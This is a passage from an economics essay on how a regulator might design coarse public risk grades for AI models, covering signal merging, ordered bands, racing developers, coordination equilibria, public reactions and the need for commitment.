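Allowing one signal value per action barely limits the signal when the audience has infinitely many possible actions. In *Information Design for Hybrid Work under Infectious Disease Transmission Risk*, for example, workers' attendance can take any level, so the relevant number is K, the number of intervals of posterior means that lead to an acceptable outcome.

The planner can merge two signal values whose posterior means lie in the same interval, because the average of two numbers in an interval is also in that interval. It can also merge two values that fail, meaning that their posterior means lie outside every interval. If their average also lies outside, nothing changes, and if it lands in an interval, the planner gains. After all the mergers, at most one value remains for each of the K intervals and one for the failures, so the signal needs at most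 K + 1 values.

The planner often needs fewer values. If the prior mean is already acceptable (R1), it can stay silent. If the prior mean is above every interval (R2) or below every interval (R3), two values are enough for any K. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the acceptable intervals run from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.3 to 0.4. The best rule is to publish "low" for the safest 80% of cases, whose mean risk is 0.4, just as it would be if the upper interval were the only one. Targeting the lower interval would cover fewer cases. If the planner put the safest 40% into a value with a mean of 0.2, every remaining risk would be above 0.4, so no group of them could have a mean in the upper interval. Shah and colleagues prove that moving probability from a more distant interval to the one nearest the prior mean always helps the planner, so the best rule divides the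 range of risk at a single point.

In R4, where the prior mean falls in a gap between two acceptable intervals, one cut may not be enough. In the paper's example, risk is uniform from 0 to 1 and the two intervals are narrow, around 0.4 and 0.6. Silence leaves the mean at 0.5, which is in neither interval. If the planner cuts the range in two, the averages of the two bands are always 0.5 apart, while the intervals are about 0.2 apart, so at most one band can succeed. The best ordered bands assign one signal value to all risks up to about 0.8 and succeed about 80% of the time.

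The planner can always succeed by using a lottery to choose which value to publish. For risks below 0.5, it publishes "low" with probability 0.7 and "high" with probability 0.3, and for risks above 0.5 it reverses these probabilities. The posterior mean is then 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high". The planner could produce the same means without a lottery by publishing "low" for risks from 0.15 to 0.65 and "high" for all others, but then the safest and riskiest cases would both be labeled "high".

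The lottery still needs only two intervals of risk, one on each side of 0.5. Shah and colleagues describe this as their general result for a fixed acceptable set, but their proofs cover only R1 to R3 and the part of R4 in which two acceptable posterior means can account for every case. In the rest of R4, the planner can compute the best posterior means by solving a few convex optimisation problems, one for each possible position of the failing value among the intervals.

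None of this affects a regulator that always wants a yes-or-no developer to restrict, because it has only one interval to aim at.

### Why the best rule never gets much more complicated

When only the posterior mean matters, the best rule never needs anything more complex than the two devices in the last example. In *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) prove that there is always a best rule that divides the range of risk into intervals and, within each interval, reveals the exact risk, gives all the risks one value, or splits them between two values. They call such a rule bi-pooling. In one of their examples, the rule splits risks from 0.1 to 0.6 between two values, with means of 0.2 and 0.4, gives all risks above 0.8 a single value, and reveals the exact risk elsewhere.

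*A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) characterises the feasible distributions of posterior means, and the proof treats the set of these distributions as a convex shape. The sender's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the posterior means, so it reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the shape, meaning a point that is not a mixture of other points. Suppose a distribution has three posterior means within a range of risk where the contraction condition holds strictly. The sender can move a little probability from the middle one to the outer two while keeping the average the same, or do the reverse. Both changes give feasible distributions, and the original is a mixture of the two, so it is not an extreme point. An extreme point can therefore have at most two posterior means in such a range.

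Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack independently found the same corners in 2021. Arieli and colleagues also prove that each bi-pooling distribution is the single best distribution for some payoff, so a theory that covers every payoff must include them all.

In 2019, Dworczak and Martini provided a way to check a proposed rule. As Arieli and colleagues describe it, the check assigns each level of risk a number, called a price. The prices must form a convex curve that never falls below the sender's payoff. The regulator that wants every AI model restricted has a payoff of 0 for posterior means below 0.7 and 1 from there up. For this regulator, the price can be 0 for risks up to 0.4 and (r − 0.4) ÷ 0.3 for any higher risk r. Under any rule, the regulator's average payoff is at most the average price of the posterior means. Because the curve is convex, that is at most the average price of the models,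 which is 0.6. Publishing red above 0.4 achieves 0.6, so no rule can do better. A model with a risk of 1 has a price of 2 because the regulator can pool it with a model whose risk is 0.4 and get both restricted.

Most regulators would probably prefer ordered bands, in which each value covers one unbroken range of risk. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists cases from earlier work in which using only such bands doesn't lower the payoff the sender can achieve. In these cases, the sender's payoff is convex in the posterior mean, concave in it, or convex up to some point and concave after it. A payoff that steps once from 0 to 1 belongs to the last group.

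Chen and colleagues prove that ordered bands always achieve at least half of what the best rule with the same number of values can. According to *No Extra Signals Needed* by Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), if every level of risk is equally likely, the guarantee rises to two-thirds with three or more values but stays at half with two. Their bad case for two values has acceptable posterior means just inside 1/4 and 3/4, such as 0.26 and 0.74. Two ordered bands can produce only one of these means and succeed at most 52% of the time, while an out-of-order rule with two values always succeeds. With a third band, only the top 4% of cases fail, because lines at 0.52 and 0.96 give the first two bands averages of 0.26 and 0.74.

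The loss from using ordered grades can also be tiny. Chen and colleagues imagine a school whose students' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better of two companies hires students with an expected score of at least 80, and the other hires those with at least 40. Each hire is worth 1 to the school at the better company and 0.9 at the other. The best rule gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5, which is worth an average of 0.925 per student. Giving an A only to students above 80 keeps the grades in order and gives the school 0.92, and the school doesn't have to justify giving its weakest students an A.

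### When the acceptable set depends on the risk

When what the regulator accepts depends on the true risk, signal values can still be merged, and a developer making a yes-or-no decision still needs only two. However, the best rule may no longer divide risk into ordered bands.

The grades stay in order of risk in the running example because the riskiest models are both the ones society most wants to stop and the ones that most raise the average of a red grade. But suppose developers would publish the weights of models with risks between 0.3 and 0.4, which nobody could then recall, and would keep riskier models on their own servers. The regulator might then want to stop the models between 0.3 and 0.4 and those above 0.7, but accept the release of all the others. If it publishes red for exactly the models it wants to stop, their average risk is 0.725, the developer restricts them all, and every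 decision is acceptable. Ordered bands cannot achieve this because no band that includes risks between 0.3 and 0.4 can average 0.7. With ordered bands, the regulator does best by publishing red only for risks above 0.7, which makes 90% of decisions acceptable.

Shah and colleagues have their own example of pooling distant risks, with a much smaller advantage. The planner's payoff is the gap between the share of workers at home and a third of the risk. Every set of ordered bands earns 1/3, while pooling risks below 0.2 with those above 0.95, and giving the rest another value, earns about 0.338. (Their printed figure of 0.485 appears to be a slip, since the rule they give for it also earns exactly 1/3.)

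They find such rules by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The planner divides the risk into N levels, where level *j* has a risk of vⱼ and a probability of pⱼ. It then looks for zⱼᵢ, the probability that the risk is at level *j* and the published value is *i*. If the planner's payoff in that case is cⱼᵢ, it maximises the sum of cⱼᵢ × zⱼᵢ over all levels and values, subject to these constraints:

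- For each level *j*, the zⱼᵢ add up to pⱼ, and none is negative.
- For each value *i*, lᵢ × Σⱼ zⱼᵢ ≤ Σⱼ vⱼzⱼᵢ ≤ uᵢ × Σⱼ zⱼᵢ.

The second constraint keeps the posterior mean after value *i* between lᵢ and uᵢ, the range in which the audience responds as the planner intends. The posterior mean is a ratio of two sums, so multiplying through by the probability of value *i* makes the constraint linear.

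For the running example, the regulator could divide the range of risk into 20 equal steps and represent each by its midpoint. With two signal values, that gives 40 unknowns, and the solution is again a signal that is red when the risk is above 0.4. Shah and colleagues prove that the method gets arbitrarily close to the true optimum as the steps become finer, if the planner's payoff changes only gradually with risk and attendance. An acceptable set with sharp edges, like the one in the running example, does not meet that condition, so a regulator would need another check on the answer.

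When a developer's losses are capped, the posterior mean no longer determines its decision. If its choice is yes-or-no, the signal still needs only two values, because the merging argument uses the expected gain from restriction and works for any D(r). *Persuasion and Matching* calls the general problem, where more than the mean matters, "far less well understood". According to *Assortative Information Disclosure*, when the audience has a continuous scale of responses rather than a yes-or-no choice, the best signal in such problems typically pools at most two states under each value, so pooling whole bands is a special feature of problems where only the mean matters.

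### Where merging fails

The merging argument requires a developer that maximises its expected payoff, but Anunrojwong and colleagues study decision-makers who do not. In their main example, four states are equally likely, and the decision-maker acts only if it assigns a probability of at least two-thirds to a single one of the first three.

In the case of AI, the four states might be that a model can help with cyberattacks, that it can help make biological weapons, that it can escape its developer's control, or that it is safe. The developer restricts a model only if it is at least two-thirds sure which danger the model poses, perhaps because its board wants a specific reason. The regulator names the danger whenever there is one, and names one of the three at random if the model is safe. Each warning is right three times in four, so the developer restricts every model. But if the regulator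 merges the warnings into a single value, "dangerous", every model gets that value, so the developer learns nothing and releases everything. With two values, the regulator can get the developer to restrict at most 3/8 of models.

Merging signal values fails here because the beliefs that lead to restriction lie in three separate regions, and an average of beliefs from different regions can fall outside all of them. For a developer that maximises its expected payoff, the beliefs that lead to each decision form one convex region, so their averages stay inside it. Without convexity, the regulator may need as many values for a single decision as there are states, though it still never needs more than that in total.

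A simple dislike of uncertainty can also mean that merging signals changes a developer's decision. Suppose a developer restricts a model when the average risk plus twice the standard deviation is at least 0.7. It would release a model with a known risk of 0.1 or 0.6. If the regulator sends the same signal for both risks and they are equally likely, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives 0.85, so the developer restricts the model in both cases. Because merging adds uncertainty, the regulator can safely merge two signals that would each lead this developer to restrict a model, but not two that would each lead it to release one.

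Anunrojwong and colleagues mention that later decisions can also cause the problem. Two signal values might both lead a developer to hold a model back today, but one might lead it to add safeguards next month and the other to abandon the model. Merging the two values would change what the developer does next month. The argument holds again if each complete plan counts as a separate action, but then the regulator may need more values.

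### Few values do not make a rule easy to follow

The number of values a signal can take does not determine how easy it is to understand. An exact risk score can take infinitely many values, but the rule behind it is simple. A rule that publishes "low" for risks from 0.15 to 0.65 and "high" for all other risks would confuse most people, even though it uses only two values.

Out-of-order rules can create bad incentives as well as confusion. Arieli and colleagues give the example of credit ratings, where a bank might sue if riskier banks got a better rating, or might take unnecessary risks to improve its own. In the example with published weights, a developer whose model has a risk of 0.38 could change its grade from red to green by making the model slightly more dangerous. A lottery can avoid this, and Arieli and colleagues prove that at least one best rule makes a riskier case at least as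 likely as a safer one to get a high value. A company that got the worse grade by chance might still object.

An audience that does not know the rule has to infer it. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, the receiver sees a value in each round, acts on its current estimate of the rule and then learns the true state. If the sender's payoffs range from 0 to 1, its loss, compared with having an audience that knows the rule, is at most

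Σₛ √(P(s) ÷ k) × ν(s) ÷ d(s)

Here *k* is the number of rounds, P(s) is the probability of value *s*, and ν(s) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the state after seeing that value. The distance from the receiver's posterior belief to the nearest belief at which it would change its decision is d(s). If the signal has *m* equally frequent values and ν ÷ d is the same for all of them, the bound is proportional to √(m ÷ k), so doubling the number of values doubles the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee.

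The distance d(s) can matter more than the number of values. Signaling red above 0.4 leaves the developer exactly indifferent, so the distance is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. In simulations, rules designed for an audience that already knew them did badly with an audience that had to learn them, because many of the posteriors they produced left the audience indifferent between choices. In one simulation, a planner warned visitors to a city about 20 possible incidents. The rule designed for fully informed visitors relied on four alerts. The rule designed for visitors with 100 rounds of experience relied on two, and it made the visitors' best choice more distinct from the next best.

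A regulator that graded a dozen frontier models a year would need more than eight years to complete a hundred rounds. Developers would not always learn the true risk afterwards, especially for models they had held back. A regulator can avoid most of this delay by announcing its rule in terms that developers understand, which favours ordered bands with a small margin above the developer's threshold.

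Some experimental evidence also supports coarse signals. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) in which people making decisions with AI assistance, including loan specialists, did better with coarse information than with a more informative continuous signal.

### Does a coarse signal withhold what the public is owed?

A red or green grade leaves out most of what the regulator has found. Taxpayers fund the tests and bear part of the risk, so they may feel entitled to know whether a red model's risk is 0.41 or 0.99.

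One answer to the charge of deception is that the rule is public. Anyone can read that red means a risk above 0.4, so nobody who understands the rule is misled about what red means. But people who know the rule still don't know the score, and a public rule may serve only the regulator. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is just as open, and half of the defendants the judge convicts are innocent.

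A better defence is that keeping the exact score from the developer can protect members of the public who have no say in the release and no use for the score themselves. In the running example, the average harm to everyone other than the developer is 0.245 under full disclosure and 0.08 under the best rule.

But some people do have a use for the exact score. A hospital might be willing to use only models with a risk below 0.1, and it can't identify those from a green grade. The regulator could give the hospital the score in confidence, but the score might then reach the developer. The regulator could instead publish all the scores a year later, but a developer that learned its restricted model had a risk of only 0.5 would then release it. While the scores stay secret, nobody outside the regulator can check that a red model scored above 0.4.

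## Rival developers and a watching public

Each office worker is keener to go in when others stay at home. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, and they are why each posterior mean had only one equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In a race between AI developers, choices can instead reinforce each other, which makes them strategic complements. If one developer releases a model, a rival that holds back may lose customers, so the release makes the rival more eager to release too. The same public signal can then lead to two different outcomes.

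### Two developers, two equilibria

Suppose two developers have models with the same risk, and the regulator publishes one grade for both. The payoffs are as before, except that restricting while the rival releases costs 0.1. If the posterior mean is *m*, each developer gets:

| | Rival restricts | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | 0 | −0.1 |
| Developer releases | 0.7 − m | 0.7 − m |

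A developer that expects its rival to restrict will also restrict once *m* reaches 0.7. If it expects its rival to release, it will restrict only once *m* reaches 0.8. Between 0.7 and 0.8, both restricting and both releasing are equilibria. At 0.75, for example, each developer gets 0 if both restrict and −0.05 if both release, so both would prefer to restrict together. But a developer that restricted alone would get −0.1.

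The rule that worked for one developer, red above 0.4, gives a posterior mean of 0.7 after red, at the bottom of this band. Under that rule, 95% of decisions are still acceptable if the developers trust each other, but only 35% are if they don't, because they then release everything. To guarantee restriction after red, the regulator must raise the cut-off to just above 0.6, which moves the posterior mean above 0.8. The developers then release all the models with risks between 0.35 and 0.6, and the share of acceptable decisions falls to about 75%. Society's average payoff per model falls from 0.12 to about 0.06.

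Full disclosure does even worse if the developers distrust each other. They restrict only models with risks above 0.8, so 55% of decisions are acceptable. Society's average payoff is −0.08, which is worse than if nobody released anything.

If a developer loses *p* instead of 0.1 by restricting alone, the cut-off that guarantees restriction is just above 0.4 + 2*p*. At *p* = 0.3 the cut-off reaches 1, so no signal can guarantee restriction.

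Some developers talk as if their choices were complements. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental support. It links unsafe choices to falling behind and to what the opponent does, although these findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised race.

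The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both hold back. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that releases alone also gains 0.1 by taking its rival's customers. Each developer then restricts only when *m* reaches 0.8, whatever it expects its rival to do, so trusting the rival would not change its decision.

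A rival that ignores the regulator has much the same effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right about the Chinese developers, an American developer in the example has a fixed threshold of 0.8, and the equilibrium in which everyone restricts no longer exists.

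### Planning for the worst equilibrium

A regulator that cannot tell which equilibrium its rule will produce may choose the rule by assuming the worst one, an approach called adversarial equilibrium selection. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) apply it to bank stress tests, where a policymaker who fears a run has little reason to trust investors to stay calm. They find the worst case by discarding any choice that is bad for an investor whatever the others do, then any choice that is bad given the choices that remain, and so on.

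If everyone has the same information, this elimination soon stops. Each receiver does what the regulator wants only if that is best whatever the others do, and the best rule is a pass/fail test with a single cut-off, which for the two developers is the one just above 0.6.

This may be too pessimistic. Ebert, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*, study the milder assumption that players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, this is the equilibrium a player would pick if it thought the other equally likely to make either choice. In the example, a developer with that belief expects to lose 0.05 by restricting, so it restricts when *m* is at least 0.75.

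| What the regulator assumes | Cut-off | Chance of an acceptable decision | Society's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers trust each other | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Each thinks the other equally likely to restrict or release | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The worst equilibrium | Just above 0.60 | About 0.75 | About 0.06 |

The regulator could also get close to the middle row in the worst case if it were allowed to send private messages. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) work out how much such messages can achieve when players choose adversarially. The regulator could number its warnings and give the two developers consecutive numbers in random order. It would use number 1 rarely, and only for models risky enough that the recipient restricts whatever its rival does. A developer with number 2 knows that its rival has either 1 or 3, and restricts because it might be 1. A developer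 with number 3 restricts because its rival might have 2, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number. Apart from the holder of number 1, each developer sees roughly an even chance that its rival has a lower number, so an expected risk slightly above 0.75 is enough to make it restrict.

It's a clever scheme, but the signal is no longer public, and the developers would have every reason to compare notes.

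Controlling when information is released may help where secrecy can't. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies players who act repeatedly while a designer decides when to release information. As long as players' beliefs are not so pessimistic that the designer's preferred action is a bad choice whatever the others do, the designer can stay silent and credibly promise to release information if players stray from that action. This promise insures each player against what the others might do. A regulator might similarly promise a further test report if one developer deployed its model while the others held back, though the report would come too late if that developer had already published the model's weights.

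### When a pass or fail is enough

Inostroza and Pavan's main results concern investors who each have some private information about a bank. The bank has strength θ and survives if the share of investors who invest in it is greater than 1 − θ. A bank with θ above 1 survives even if nobody invests, one with θ of 0 or less always fails, and the survival of any bank in between depends on how many invest.

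The best policy gets all investors to do the same thing. After a bank passes, each investor knows that the others will invest but can't tell why. Some invest because they think the bank would survive anyway, and others because they expect the first group to invest. If everyone learned exactly how strong a middling bank was, nobody would be sure enough to go first, and the worst case would be a run.

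A simple pass-or-fail result is best if no announcement can change which investors are more optimistic. This requires investors' private signals to satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a high signal becomes more likely relative to a low one as the bank gets stronger.

In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, the regulator does better by publishing three values than two. The bank's strength, θ, is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2, and investing pays only if the chance of survival is at least *c*, a number between 1/2 and 8/15. If the regulator passes every bank with θ above 0, an investor who expects nobody else to invest puts the bank's chance of survival at exactly 1/2. This is below *c*, so everyone may stay away.

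Suppose the regulator also says whether a passing bank's strength, θ, is "intermediate" (5/6 to 7/6) or "extreme" (anything else above 0). After "extreme", investors with a high private signal see an 8/15 chance that the bank needs no help (θ above 1), so they invest, and those with a low signal follow. After "intermediate", the low-signal investors see a 2/3 chance that the bank needs no help, so they invest first and the others follow. In both cases, every bank that could survive does. Two developers with private evidence of their own might likewise need a public signal with more grades than red and green.

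Even a pass/fail rule need not have a single cut-off. Inostroza and Pavan prove that a cut-off is best if, among other conditions, the regulator's gain from saving a bank rises fast enough with the bank's strength. If the regulator gains the same from every rescue, it may do better to fail some stronger banks and pass some weaker ones, because this makes it harder for investors to agree that a bank is in the vulnerable range. A regulator that maximises the chance of an acceptable decision likewise gains the same from every acceptable decision. The case for a cut-off is stronger if the regulator maximises society's average payoff.

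### What rivals learn about each other's progress

When a regulator reports that a model is dangerously good at hacking, as AISI did with OpenAI's models, competitors also learn how far ahead its developer is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what this kind of knowledge does to safety. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance *k* is x − s, and state 1 wins with probability

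e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead counts. The winner's technology works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. Otherwise it causes a disaster and both get 0.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases:

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** States don't know whether cutting corners would help them, so they take few risks. This case is always at least as safe as the next.
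- **Each state knows only its own.** Weak states gamble and strong ones are more careful.
- **Everyone knows both.** States that find they are far apart relax, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead.

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the most decisive race, the better performer always wins, and a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ η, up to 1, where η is enmity. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of about 0.11 and an 89% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk.

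The historical cases show both effects. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the US would give up the race. The US privately believed it was far behind, but it built missiles as fast as it could. It found in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four. Sputnik was a real and public achievement, and it also set off a race because the US was close enough to launch its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

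When two developers are closely matched, a regulator has reason to worry about publishing a precise score for each. A single grade for both, or a coarse grade for each, reveals less about the gap between them.

But secrecy is dangerous too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it's high, pacing (keeping level with safety research) is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, as in the band from 0.7 to 0.8 in the running example. If the firms see each other's models only after a delay, pacing remains an equilibrium in this middle range only when the delay is short, because a longer delay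 lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

The two models give different results on openness largely because Emery-Xu's states choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's choices. That makes prompt news about who is holding back more useful than news about who is ahead, though a capability test tends to reveal both.

Even the first kind of news can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when detection is fast enough.

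### Warnings from a competitor

A developer that finds evidence of danger could warn its rivals directly, but they may suspect a trick to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two labs with private warning systems. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. The labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which fear of losing their place in the race makes them wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. Showing only the most alarming evidence can also destroy trust in the rest. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

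In the running example, a little suspicion is enough to make a warning ineffective. Suppose a developer warns its rival of "red", meaning a risk above 0.6. If the rival believes the warning, its posterior mean is 0.8. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer would say "red" whatever the risk, the mean drops to about 0.68, below even the 0.7 at which trusting developers would restrict. The drop is this large because a liar says "red" far more often than an honest developer does.

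A regulator doesn't compete for customers, so it lacks the most obvious motive to exaggerate risks. Developers abroad may still distrust its warnings if they think it favours its own country's companies. Evidence that they could come close to reproducing on their own would help convince them, but publishing it might also help them catch up.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

The running example assumes that a developer avoids the harm by holding back. In a global catastrophe it might not. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two states, each of which can deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both sides lose *D*. The second mover gets a share *S* of the prize, so the payoffs are

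- Leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is more than I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π), however large *D* is. Suppose π is 0.9, *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing. A state will deploy for any prize above 1.1, although it expects a loss unless the prize is above 12.2. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region".

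A regulator that announces a higher *D* therefore does not change developers' decisions to deploy. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules about who pays. Bad news about π has some effect, because an unsafe system is also less likely to win the prize. If π falls to 0.5, the threshold for deploying rises to 2, but the break-even prize rises to 102.

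A warning can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85. It deploys for any prize above 0.56 when *D* is 10, and for any prize when *D* is 20, because it wants to keep the technology out of its rival's hands. Comparable grades for both sides might correct a side's belief that it is more careful, whereas a general alarm about AI would strengthen it.

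Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that, in the running example, one release exposes both developers to the full harm and a second release adds none. If its rival releases, a developer gets 0.7 − *m* by releasing and −0.1 − *m* by restricting, so it releases at any level of risk. But if its rival restricts, it still prefers to restrict once *m* reaches 0.7. A regulator that plans for the worst equilibrium then has no signal that works, while one able to rely on the developers to trust each other can keep using red above 0.4.

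*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes, contrary to Tan, that a greater hazard makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond. Which model is more accurate depends on whether developers can see each other hold back and react in time.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If the leader alone had to pay an extra 100 after a catastrophe, for instance through liability or a bond posted in advance, the deployment threshold in the numerical example would rise from 1.1 to 12.2. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither would gain by deploying first.

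*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race between three labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from someone else's scenario, so the difference between the two risks matters more than either figure. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

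This is a reason for a regulator to grade all the leading developers at the same time, rather than grade each model as it comes in. Gan also argues that safety audits alone would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. A grade that only certifies a lab's safety work could have the same weakness.

### Customers, investors and insurers

People other than developers also read public grades. Suppose a single developer loses 0.025 in business if it releases a model that the regulator has graded red. Releasing a red model is then worth 0.675 − r, so the developer restricts it if the posterior mean of its risk is 0.675 or more. The average risk of models above 0.35 is 0.675, so the regulator can set the threshold for red at 0.35, where society wants it. The developer then restricts every red model, and every decision is acceptable. It never loses the business,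 because it never releases a red model.

The loss that closes the gap is less than 4% of the value of release before any harm (0.7). With two developers and the worst equilibrium, the loss has to be just over 0.125, or about 18% of that value. A smaller loss might be enough if customers also avoid the rival's red model, because a developer that holds back would then lose fewer customers.

The reaction to a red grade discourages release only if it penalizes releasing the model, not just receiving the grade. If investors mark down a company's shares as soon as its model is graded red, whether or not the company releases it, the company has no extra reason to hold the model back, but it does have a reason to avoid testing. Insurers can discourage release by charging more to cover a red-graded model in public use, but not if they refuse to cover AI at all, because then no premium depends on the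 grade.

Investors may instead encourage release. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI in July 2026, so a delayed release could alarm many shareholders. If restricting a model lowers the developer's payoff by 0.03 through lost investor confidence, and releasing it under red lowers the payoff by 0.025 through lost customers, the developer ends up with a slightly stronger incentive to release. The regulator would then have to raise its cut-off from 0.40 to 0.41. Different audiences may also care about different things. Inostroza and Pavan mention separate work by Inostroza on bank disclosures to several groups of investors, each interested in a different part of the balance sheet.

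### Over-reaction and indifference

In the example, a public that over-reacts to a red signal does no harm as long as the regulator sets its threshold at 0.35 and tests accurately, because the developer already restricts every red model. Fear that spreads to green models also has little effect, because their average risk is 0.175 and the developer would keep releasing them unless it lost more than 0.525 in business.

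The danger is that a strong public reaction can make developers act on an uninformative grade. If releasing a red model lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2, a regulator that wants every model restricted can grade them all red. The developer learns nothing and still expects a risk of 0.5, but with the added penalty, that risk is enough to make it restrict every model. Customers who understood the regulator's rule would stop reacting to the grade, but those frightened by the word "red" might not, and the regulator would then have imposed a ban without any legal power to do so.

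Indifference may be the more likely problem. AI capabilities now jump from month to month, and the forum post *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people who only skim the headlines can hardly tell a large jump from steady progress, just as spectators at a racetrack see the same blur whether a car passes at 150 or 400 miles an hour. The post doesn't measure this, but a monthly series of red grades could plausibly lose its effect in the same way. Researchers have measured how people react to published grades in other industries. Public attention to the grades may also make it harder for a regulator to depart from its rule.

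A regulator that relies on a public reaction can do much worse if the reaction is weaker than expected. Suppose it signals red above 0.35, expecting a single developer to lose 0.025, but the developer loses only 0.02. The developer's threshold is then 0.68, just too high for red to work, and the chance of an acceptable decision falls from 1 to 0.35. If the regulator had kept the cutoff at 0.4, that chance would have been 0.95 whether or not the public reacted.

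## What commitment requires and what is left without it

A signal rule works only if developers believe that the regulator will follow it. To commit, the regulator must fix the rule before it sees the test result, publish the rule and then follow it. Even after fixing and publishing the rule, a regulator that cares only about the public will sometimes want to break it.

### The temptation to warn

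Suppose a model in the running example turns out to have a risk of 0.38. Society wants it restricted, but the best rule is to publish red only when the risk is above 0.4, so the model gets green. The developer releases it, and society loses 0.06. If the regulator published red just this once, the developer would hold the model back.

Developers can work this out too. If they expect the regulator to publish red whenever it wants a model restricted, they can infer from red only that the risk is above 0.35. The effect is the same as announcing a line at 0.35. The average risk of red models is then too low for developers to hold any of them back, and the chance of an acceptable decision falls from 0.95 to 0.35. By trying to stop the 5% of models with risks between 0.35 and 0.4, the regulator loses its influence over the 60% with risks above 0.4.

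Adding a "dark red" signal for the worst models would not help. If any signal made developers hold back, the regulator would use it for every model above 0.35, and the average for those models would again be 0.675. Cheap talk therefore achieves no more than silence here, even though the regulator and a fully informed developer would agree on 65% of all models.

If the regulator broke its rule and nobody suspected, society's average payoff would rise by 0.0025 per model, but it would fall by 0.42 per model once developers stopped believing the grades.

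### What can stand in for a promise

Other arrangements can do some of the work of a binding rule:

| What the regulator can do | Best chance of an acceptable decision |
|---|---|
| Follow a binding rule, red above 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Say anything, with no binding rule | 0.35 |
| Publish the exact result or stay silent | 0.65 |
| Prove that the risk is at least 0.4 without showing the number | 0.95 |
| Say anything to a developer whose threshold is 0.675 | 1 |
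| Bind itself to a crude test, but not to an honest report | 0.95 |

A regulator that can only publish the exact result or stay silent will publish results of 0.7 or more, and the developer will restrict those models. If the regulator publishes a result of 0.5, the developer will release the model. Staying silent also leads to a release, because the regulator would want to stay silent about every model above 0.35, and the average result for those models is at most 0.675, which is below 0.7.

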